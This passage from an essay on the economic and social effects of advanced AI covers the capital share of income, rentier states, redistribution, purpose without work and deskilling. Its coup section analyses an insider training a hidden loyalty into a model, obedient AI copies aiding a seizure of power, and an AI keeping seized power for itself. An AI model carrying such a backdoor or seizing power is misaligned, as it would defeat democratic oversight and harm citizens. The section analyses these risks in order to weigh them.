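The economist Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would approach 100%. The share would get that high only if new machines always earned more than investors require, however many machines already existed. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, plus compensation for the machine's loss of value. AI hardware goes out of date fast, and Albrecht thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible. New machines would then have to yield 33% a year forever. If the yield fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps with its share of income at 70% or 80%.

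This weakens the essay's most extreme conclusion, that the heirs of today's richest investors would end up with approximately everything. It is much less reassuring for people without capital, because an economy that paid 80% of its income to owners of capital would still leave most people dependent on the other 20%, unless ownership became far more equal than it is now.

So far nothing of the kind has shown up in the national accounts. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calculates from official statistics that American workers' share of income, after taxes and depreciation, is near its long-run average of 69%. Trammell and Patel point to a rise in capital's share to as much as 44% in one broad sector, though they add that the figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calls a lasting fall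 in labor's share highly unlikely because displaced workers tend to find other jobs, but this reasoning assumes that machines will leave other jobs for them.

Unequal ownership can hurt people well before most income goes to capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises total consumption, but households with low skills and few assets consume less than they would have without it. Stopping automation is an expensive way to help them. In a version of the model where automation speeds up investment, a tax high enough to prevent automation cuts total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by about 39%.

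Some readers thought Trammell and Patel were worrying about the wrong thing. The blogger Zvi writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily take a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies. He accepts one good reason to mind such inequality, which is that great wealth soon becomes power. He also doubts that anyone would keep respecting today's property rights in such a world, so even the owners might not be safe.

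### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a reason to expect that governments would stop looking after people who owned nothing. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, they argue that being needed protects people. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts, because educated people with reliable contracts earn more and pay more tax. Citizens who earn money can also fund parties, strike and make demands.

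A state that lives on oil is an example of what political scientists call a rentier state. Many of them think the easy income leads its rulers to neglect their people, a pattern known as the resource curse. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The average rich country gets only about 11.5% from taxes on companies, and much of the rest from taxing what people earn and spend. If machines did the work, more of that revenue would come from the companies that owned them, and rulers would have less to gain from educating people. In a version of this argument that Drago quotes in an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine adds that AI that replaces labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

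The resource curse could be worse with machines than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and it has some reason to educate them before the oil runs out. A state with good enough machines would not need people for those jobs, and it would have less reason to educate them because its income might not run out.

But oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout that period. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers build hospitals and schools when they face a credible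 threat of revolt and keep the money when they feel safe. Drago and Laine reply that machines would remove this threat too, since they could spot a revolt early and put it down without soldiers.

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and by most measures its people live very well. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. But Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Most of the rest comes from an economy that needs Norwegians to work, so the state has never been in the position Drago and Laine describe.

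Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, and found no sign that rising resource income made a country more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

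This research supports a weaker claim than the essays make. Resource income seems to help rulers who already face few checks, and it does little damage where checks are strong. If Andersen and Ross are right, the dangerous moment for AI would come when a government can fund itself with income from machines, which may be well after companies start to earn that income. None of these studies covers a country that could do without its people's work altogether.

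### Taking a state without an army

A coup is a more serious danger than neglect. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize full control of a state.

One argument about who would hold power starts from the premise that people who want to take over a country have always needed a lot of help. In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also refuse to help, by leaving orders unsigned or leaking them. The premise is hard to dispute, although plenty of coups have succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed.

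The argument holds only if machines can do the work of those soldiers and officials. Software could read intercepted messages, draft decrees and track down opponents well before robots could control a street. A general who wanted to use force would therefore have to wait longer than an elected leader who wanted to weaken the courts and the civil service from within. Armies are slow to change their equipment and can require human officers in the chain of command, but they will face pressure to drop that requirement if a rival's machines react faster than people can.

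The plotters also need the machines to obey them. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could demand systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and every copy that the army or a ministry installed would have the same loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

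Replacing people with copies of one AI model turns many separate decisions into one. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each is 95% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so if the model is 95% likely to obey, the plot has about a 95% chance of getting all the help it needs. The true difference is smaller, because real officers watch one another before they choose and a plot can survive some refusals. Copying can also hinder a plot, since a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them everywhere at once, and nobody could bribe or frighten it. Much therefore depends on who trains the models and who is allowed to inspect them.

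Finally, the plot can succeed only if nobody else has machines good enough to stop it. This seems to be the weakest premise as long as several companies have systems of similar strength, because courts, legislatures and other parts of the state could use those systems. The premise would be much stronger if one company or government pulled far ahead, as might happen in Good's intelligence explosion.

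The scenario described by the four premises is possible but not especially likely, at least if there are several strong developers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise treats the collapse of democracy under concentrated AGI as a tail risk, meaning an improbable but very bad outcome. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised a further problem for the plotters. They would have to trust machines to seize power for them, with few people left to check the machines, so a machine with its own aims could keep the power for itself.

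### What would keep a remedy in place?

Governments should find it easy to raise money to share. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as everyone's combined income today. Trammell and Patel add that governments could tax more freely because they would no longer need to preserve the incentive to work hard. But voters would have less leverage to demand a share, because they would have lost the power to strike, withhold income tax or refuse to serve in the army.

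Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power by other means. They write that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary to production, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy widely. They hope societies could turn that ability into a say in how laws are made. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people might lose influence to AI, replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to keep its people few and closely watched. Kulveit's argument is stronger, which leaves the untested hope that law and the vote would keep protecting people whose work nobody needs.

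**Competition between developers** depends least on goodwill, because each company and government has its own reasons to resist a rival that tries to take over. It also keeps prices down, but it doesn't improve people's bargaining power, since ten competing firms can do without workers as easily as one can. Competition could end if one company pulled far ahead. The state could use competition law to break up that company, but only if the state were still more powerful.

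**Open-weight models** are systems whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run them. No later government can take back every copy, which makes this the hardest remedy to reverse. But a model is of limited use without compute, which costs money. People who rely on downloaded models will also fall behind unless companies keep publishing new ones, which they can stop doing at any time. Publishing models would also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

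**Taxation** may have to shift to new sources as AI advances. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on wages to yield less as capital's share of income grows, and taxes on consumption to take over. Consumption taxes might later fail too. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a hypothetical stage in which AI companies run themselves and reinvest nearly all their surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little profit, pay or human consumption to tax. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, would reduce inequality at first but stop mattering in the long run, because AI software's share of income shrinks as other things, such as hardware, become the bottleneck.

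That leaves capital, and economists disagree sharply about taxing it. Albrecht warns that the burden would fall on workers. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the state takes half, machines must earn 8% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, and people who work with machines earn less. This objection is serious while most people still live on wages. It is weak in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where people earn little from wages and the state can give the revenue to those who need it. The tax would still slow growth there. In the example of the two households, a 20% tax on returns would leave the savers with $6.4 million after 30 years instead of $10.1 million.

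The economist Tom Holden, in a reply that Zvi reports, would tax consumption instead, because how well people live depends on what they consume. Trammell and Patel answer that this would leave ownership, and therefore power, as concentrated as before. They would rather tax capital and large inheritances. Either tax would need governments to cooperate. An investor who sent all new investment abroad would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home if the return were 5% a year, but only one year if it were 100%. A country that refused to cooperate might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others, and they could no longer punish it.

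**Public ownership** would give the public a share of the gains without having to tax unwilling owners. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the biggest AI companies, one of several proposals described in the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*. The think tank objects that all of them wrongly assume capital can gain only at labour's expense. Even if that is right about today's economy, it does not apply to one in which labour has little to contribute. A harder problem is that a state that owned the machines would be the rentier state that Drago and Laine fear, and anyone planning a coup would have much more to gain. Norway limits what its government may spend from the oil fund, and although a majority in parliament can change the rule, it has lasted because Norwegians can vote out politicians who abuse it.

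**A basic income**, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, is simple to run but just as simple to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved it to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the authority to do so. Voters then chose a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has mostly kept paying less than the old formula would give, even though residents had jobs, votes and a strong interest in the money.

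Giving everyone capital might work for longer than giving them cash. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares this approach, called universal basic capital, with a capital tax. Both can equalise incomes to the same degree, but the tax leaves ownership as unequal as before and works less well if owners can hide their assets or move them abroad. People who hold shares in their own names can vote them and go to court if somebody takes them, though the shares' value would still depend on how willing courts were to enforce their owners' rights. People can also sell their shares, and a family that did so would have no wages to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital.

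Zvi describes payments to people who have lost all their leverage as charity, whether the money comes from a government or a rich neighbour. He notes that the total would be tiny compared with overall wealth, which is the best reason to hope that someone would pay it. Equatorial Guinea is a reason for doubt, because its rulers could also have afforded to keep far more children alive.

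## Would life have a purpose without necessary work?

Even if everyone received a generous income that no government could ever cut, people might still miss what their work gave them besides money. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that many would miss it badly.

Early in the Great Depression, Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. The struggle for subsistence, until then humanity's most pressing problem, would be over or nearly over. People would then face what he called their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom and live well when they no longer had to earn a living. He dreaded this change because people had learned to strive over countless generations, and the idle rich, who had already stopped, had in his view failed disastrously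 to solve this problem. He expected most people to want some work for ages to come, and suggested sharing the remaining work through three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Average incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown within the range he predicted, but full-time employees in both countries still work more than twice his fifteen hours a week. Keynes had mentioned one possible reason himself. People can get enough of things like food and warmth, but their need to be ahead of the neighbours may have no limit. His fear remains largely untested because rich countries still need most adults to work.

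His evidence for it was thin. Besides the idle rich, he pointed to the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean and could find nothing more amusing to do. But in 1930 employers and custom kept many of these women out of other work, so they may have suffered more from being excluded than from having leisure.

### Pay, usefulness and achievement

Someone who stops working can lose a wage, the knowledge that other people need them, and the chance to do something no machine could do better. These losses are easy to confuse because they often come together, but each can happen alone. A parent at home with a baby earns nothing, though the baby depends on them completely. A clerk may be paid to write reports that help no one because nobody reads them. An amateur astronomer can be the first to see a comet, though she isn't paid and nobody's life depends on her discovery.

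A basic income could replace the clerk's wage but not the fixed hours and colleagues that come with a job, though a choir or a football club can supply some of both. A basic income could also help people to be useful for as long as others have needs that machines can't meet, because someone who doesn't have to earn the rent can nurse a sick father or coach a youth team. Keynes thought it would stay reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself.

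Once a machine nurses a father better than his son can, the son's problem is no longer a lack of time or money, so paying him more would not help. More money would also not help an amateur astronomer who hopes to discover a comet, because automated sky surveys already find most new comets and amateurs now seldom find one first.

### What happens when people stop working

The classic study of life without work is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people. Its textile factory had closed, and in about three quarters of its families nobody had a job. In the winter of 1931–32 the researchers compiled records on all 478 families, collected diaries of how people spent their days, and timed villagers walking down the main street.

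The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The men walked slowly, stopped often and could barely say afterwards how they had passed the morning. The researchers classed about seven families in ten as resigned, meaning they kept the household going but no longer planned or hoped for anything.

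The women's days kept more of their structure. Many had lost factory jobs too, but they still had homes to run and children to feed, and the researchers remarked that the women had lost their earnings but still had work to do. This suggests that being needed at home protected them from some of what happened to the men, but not all of it, since many longed to go back to the factory, and not only for the money.

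Marienthal is a poor guide to a society with a generous basic income, because its people were hungry. Families the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while the most apathetic families had about 19. Poverty may therefore explain much of the despair. The villagers also knew that people elsewhere still had jobs, so they had reason to feel they had failed.

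A later experiment separated the effects of work from those of money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One group got a job with weekly pay, another got the same money without a job, and a control group got neither. The job improved mental well-being, mostly among men, but the money alone did not. When the researchers offered the workers the chance to keep working without pay, 66% were willing.

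This is better evidence than Marienthal that cash cannot replace everything a job provides. But the refugees lived in camps with very little else to do, and the job may have helped them by filling the day, getting them out among other people or making them feel useful. In a society without necessary work, clubs and classes could do the first two.

Being out of work might also stop being shameful if nobody had a job. For *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people in a long-running German household survey. Unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, even though they were still out of work. The most likely explanation is that society expects a 60-year-old to have a job but doesn't expect it of a pensioner. However, pensioners can also feel that they have done their share of work, which people who had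 never worked could not.

Lottery winners are more like people who have money and don't need to work. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. They compared winners of large prizes with players who had had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would raise it by 0.37, a sizeable change. The gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

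Unearned wealth evidently did not ruin these people's lives, as Keynes might have feared it would. But most of them kept working. A related study of Swedish lotteries by Cesarini and others in 2017 found that winners earned only about $1,100 less a year for every $100,000 they won. Winners could also cut their hours or change jobs as they liked, and employers still wanted them.

The American nonprofit OpenResearch tested something more like a basic income. It recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and from late 2020 gave a randomly chosen 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years. The others got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, were two percentage points less likely to be in work, and spent most of the time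 they gained on leisure. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second.

The trial provides little evidence about idleness, because $1,000 a month is too little for most Americans to live on and the recipients knew that it would end. Almost all of them still had somebody who needed them to turn up, and the same is true of the lottery winners. In these studies, people did fairly well when they had money and could choose whether to work, and badly when they had lost their work and could not get it back. In a society where nobody was needed, people would have money, like the lottery winners, but like the villagers they could not choose to do useful work, and nobody has studied people in that position.

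### When leisure needs no effort either

Keynes assumed that people with free time would have things to do in it, but Bostrom (2024) questions this in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that superintelligence arrives safely, that people govern it well, and that the wealth it creates reaches everyone. Human labour would then be obsolete, and people would no longer have to do anything as a means to something else, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality".

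He distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken the jobs, but people can still garden, travel, study and bring up children. He thinks a society could adapt by educating people for leisure instead of employment. In deep redundancy, there is no longer much point in doing those activities either.

The argument depends on imagining that an activity people think they value for itself no longer has a practical purpose. A woman runs every morning and says that she loves running. If a pill kept her just as fit, she might still run on fine days, but perhaps not in the sleet. A collector enjoys hunting for old furniture, but a machine could find a better piece in a second and would know which he would like best. In each case, more of the value came from the result than the person had realised.

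Parenting is the hardest example. A review of the book in Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny that is always responsive and even has the right flaws. If children did better with such a nanny, a father who insisted on putting his daughter to bed himself would be placing his own wishes above her welfare.

The objection is that a father matters to his daughter for more than how well-adjusted she becomes. She may want him in particular, and might be hurt to learn that he had hired a machine to replace him because it was a better parent. The example works only if the machine is better for her even after counting her attachment to her parents, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that in advance. The argument is stronger for the many hours parents spend on tasks such as washing clothes, which a small child will not remember or mind someone else doing.

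Bostrom does not conclude that life in such a world would be empty. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. They could also have purposes that come from other people. For example, if a friend wants a song that someone has written for her without help, no machine can supply it. With advanced enough technology, people could also alter their own minds so that they never felt bored or useless. Kaczynski feared that the authorities would engineer the need for purpose out of people. In Bostrom's world, people could choose to do this to themselves. No one would be forcing them, but it is unclear whether they would actually be better off or just feel that way.

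Deep redundancy would require technology far beyond an AI system that can do every job, such as pills for fitness and control over moods. Much of the world Bostrom describes may therefore never exist, or may come long after the last job has gone. Shallow redundancy alone would be a problem for people who are useful mainly through their work.

### Games as the answer

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of work. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that reform will not fix this. He is more worried about what machines would do outside the workplace. People have found meaning in discovering truths, curing diseases and righting wrongs. If machines do those things, human effort will make little difference to whether they happen.

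Danaher considers two responses. People could upgrade their bodies and brains to keep pace with the machines, which he calls the "cyborg utopia". He has doubts about this because it could keep people competing to be useful as long as the machines kept improving. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people stop trying to solve the world's problems themselves and put their effort into games, crafts and invented worlds, where it does not matter that a machine could do better.

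The idea comes from *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts a rule that makes the task harder, because golf would not exist without it. A machine that could put the ball in the hole every time would therefore be no use to her.

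Suits then imagined a world where all activity except playing games had become pointless. *Yorke on Games #6* quotes the passage, in which people control automatic machines by telepathy and yachts and diamonds are as easy to pick as breadfruit in Tahiti. A man who missed carpentry could still build a house by hand, although he could have one by wishing for it. He would be choosing a harder method for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition he would be playing a game. Suits concluded that playing games is what people would have left to do when they no longer had to do anything, and that it is therefore the ideal of human existence.

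Many people would find this a poor substitute for being needed. A nurse's patients suffer if she stays at home, but a chess player's opponent can find someone else to play. Suits acknowledges this problem at the end of the book, where his Grasshopper has a vision of people discovering that all their work is really a game. They decide that their lives are not worth living, because most people want to believe they are doing something useful.

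Defenders of games can reply that players do need one another. An amateur football team with only one goalkeeper needs her on Saturday, and her teammates would not want a robot in her place. They can add that a need is bad for the person who has it. Patients need nurses because they are ill, and no decent nurse would prolong a disease to protect her sense of purpose.

This reply works, but only for people whom someone wants in particular. The goalkeeper has teammates, and Bostrom's songwriter has a friend. A bus driver today is useful to passengers who do not know his name and may not like him. If he has few friends and no family, driving the bus may be the only way anyone depends on him, and a utopia of games would offer him little unless he first made friends. He might turn to AI companions, but they would not need him either.

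Critics also ask which games could fill a lifetime. Suits did not say, and nobody can know which games a richer and cleverer society would invent. But some people already devote most of their lives to chess or Go, and have continued to do so since machines became unbeatable at both.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade no human had a realistic chance against the best programs. People kept playing chess, and Averre (2026) reports in *Chess is booming* that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members, who played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026.

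These figures overstate the number of players, since some people have several accounts and many accounts are inactive. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, a Netflix series and smartphones, so it would be wrong to credit the machines. Still, people have not lost interest in chess since 1997, even though computers have become unbeatable. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is, and they evidently mean the best human.

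Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Professionals now train with such programs every day. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, perhaps the strongest program, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had said beforehand that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He lost the first game, although his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%, and won the other two.

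Shin Jin-seo earned 250 million won (about $180,000) and a luxury car from his match against KataGo, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Sponsors paid this much for a contest that everyone knew he could not win without a handicap. Shin said that even with the handicap, he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently.

Professional Go play has also improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo played out 10,000 continuations to estimate how much worse the human's choice was than its own. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other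 superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. After 2016, players began leaving recorded sequences earlier in the game, although the growing stock of past games should have made this happen later. New moves also scored closer to familiar ones on the quality index. They averaged about 0.61 points lower before the machines and only about 0.09 lower afterwards.

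Players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a position that no earlier game in the data had followed, so there was little to memorise. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended line.

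Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of the improvement, and some players seem to have learned principles from the machines. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training could have contributed. It also measures quality with KataGo, so "better" means better by a machine's estimate.

Some players still think the game has lost something. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals copying the programs' moves instead of developing their own styles, and cites as a sign of this that Shin Jin-seo matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 40% of all professional moves in the data that Shin and colleagues used matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games took place before KataGo existed.

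Lee Sedol, the best-known player to have left, retired in 2019 and explained why to the Korean journalist Yeon (2026) in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* ("I too lost my job to AI"). He had expected to advance the technique of Go and inspire others by showing them a way forward. After AlphaGo, he had to study and follow the machines, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art, in which there should be no correct answer, but players were now studying with what amounted to an answer sheet.

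The public was still interested in Lee, but he had lost the chance to find things in Go that no machine had already found, and no payment could restore that. He was also 36, when most top players are past their best, so AlphaGo may not have been the only reason he retired. Since then he has written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he told Yeon that he was still looking for a new main pursuit. But he does not think others should give up. In March 2026 he said that every move in thousands of years of Go has carried a player's personality and emotions, and that the "human game can continue" (The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*).

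Suits's definition helps to explain why most players stayed and Lee left. A player who wants to beat another person within the rules loses nothing when a machine plays better. Lee also wanted to discover how Go should be played, and a machine that already plays better is a rival in that. Most scientists are in Lee's position. Once a machine has cured a cancer, a researcher who wanted to cure it has nothing left to do, unless she is content to solve the problem again for pleasure.

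Chess and Go show that people can keep striving, improving and drawing crowds at something machines do far better, which counters the fear that nobody would try. They don't show whether such pursuits would give people enough purpose on their own. Most of Chess.com's members also have jobs and families that depend on them, and the counts leave out anyone who found the game pointless and quit. Machines could also take away the usefulness that nurses, farmers and bus drivers get from doing work others need, which players never got from chess or Go because nobody needed a game to feed a child or heal a patient.

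## Would people lose skills, judgement and human company?

Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them, but they had a reason to keep practising, because tournament rules forbid consulting a machine during a game. Few other skills are protected by such a rule. A driver with satellite navigation stops reading maps, and a manager with a language model stops drafting letters, because the machine is quicker and often better. If people handed nearly all their work and decisions to machines, they could lose their skills and self-reliance, a loss known as enfeeblement.

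### The enfeeblement argument

E. M. Forster imagined the end of this process in his short story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation. Technicians maintain the Machine, but each understands only a small part of it. When the music becomes faulty and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain, then get used to it. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down. Nobody can mend it, and nearly everyone underground dies.

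In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason to take such stories seriously. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning what their civilisation needs to keep going. Every generation had to do this because knowledge was useless unless it was in somebody's head. Machines that can hold the knowledge and act on it would remove that need for the first time, and people might then become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

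A society can lose a skill even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose a country's engineers let a machine check their bridge designs because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Students see that no employer wants people who can do the checks, so they study something else, and forty years later the last engineer who could do them retires. Nobody in the country can then tell whether the machine's answers are right, or replace it if it fails. No single engineer or student could have saved the skill by choosing differently. Kaczynski's drift into dependence works the same way, because the person who hands over a task saves time, while the eventual loss of the skill harms everyone.

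*The enrichment paradox* (2026) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which delegating to AI erodes people's abilities, which leads them to delegate more. In the model, people stay independent until AI passes a threshold of capability, then lose their skills rapidly. Recovery takes longer than any institution plans for, but making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. These results show that the argument is coherent but don't establish that it is true, because they depend on the model's assumptions about how fast unused skills fade.

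Societies sometimes notice a loss and reverse it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill useless. It resumed lessons in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. This was fairly easy because the books, the sextants and some of the old navigators were still around.

Unlike Forster's Machine, a superintelligence could repair itself and teach people anything they had forgotten, probably better than any human teacher could. His ending therefore seems unlikely if the superintelligence is willing to help. However, people would need a reason to spend years learning something nobody required of them, and they might be unable to check the lessons without relying on the machine. Russell's remedy is a culture that values "autonomy, agency, and ability".

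Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell has misjudged what is most at risk, because people could keep all their knowledge and still become enfeebled if little mattered to them any more. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, such as letting something unexpected move you, putting a vague unease into words, committing yourself without a guarantee, and making and keeping promises. A woman who senses that something is wrong in her marriage might ask a chatbot to write to her husband. The letter may be better than the one she would have written, but she has skipped working out what is wrong.

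People could plausibly forget how to put things into words for lack of practice, since they learn this by doing it. It is less clear that they could forget how to fall in love the same way. Rousse's argument is philosophical and isn't based on measurements.

### When does losing a skill matter?

Hardly anyone misses doing long division by hand. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a person who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on that judgement.

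A practical test of whether losing a skill is dangerous is whether people without it would notice a machine's wrong answer before it did serious harm. A shopper who can't do long multiplication will still notice if twelve £3 sandwiches come to £360, and can check the sum on another calculator. A motorist whose navigation fails will see the wrong town on the road signs. Both losses are harmless. Losing the ability to navigate is dangerous for a naval officer, who may have nothing else to check her position against during an attack. It is also dangerous for a doctor who relies on software to lose the skill of finding growths in the bowel, because if the software misses one, nothing looks wrong and the patient may find out only years later.

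People often miss a machine's mistakes even when they still have the skill to do the task themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors who use AI. In one experiment, doctors read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another, doctors trained in how AI works still followed a model's bad advice.

The test gets harder to apply as machines improve, because even an expert may be unable to catch a superhuman machine's errors. In one trial in Sánchez's review, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If that held in real clinics, preserving doctors' judgement for its own sake would harm patients' health. But patients would still need their own judgement to say what they wanted from treatment and whether they felt better. Those abilities are probably the most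 worth protecting if machines surpass human experts.

### Do experts forget what they know?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare 795 unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they had used AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

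A drop of a fifth in three months would be alarming, but the study was not a controlled experiment. The patients differed somewhat before and after. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. The paper also does not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

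Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They planned the study in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps (growths of any type) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | What they found, unaided | Before using AI | After using AI |
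|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | One or more adenomas | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | One or more polyps of 5 mm or larger | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | One or more polyps of 5 mm or larger | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A moderate loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. Both studies could also be right, because many of the extra growths the software finds are very small, and doctors might get worse at spotting those without missing more large ones.

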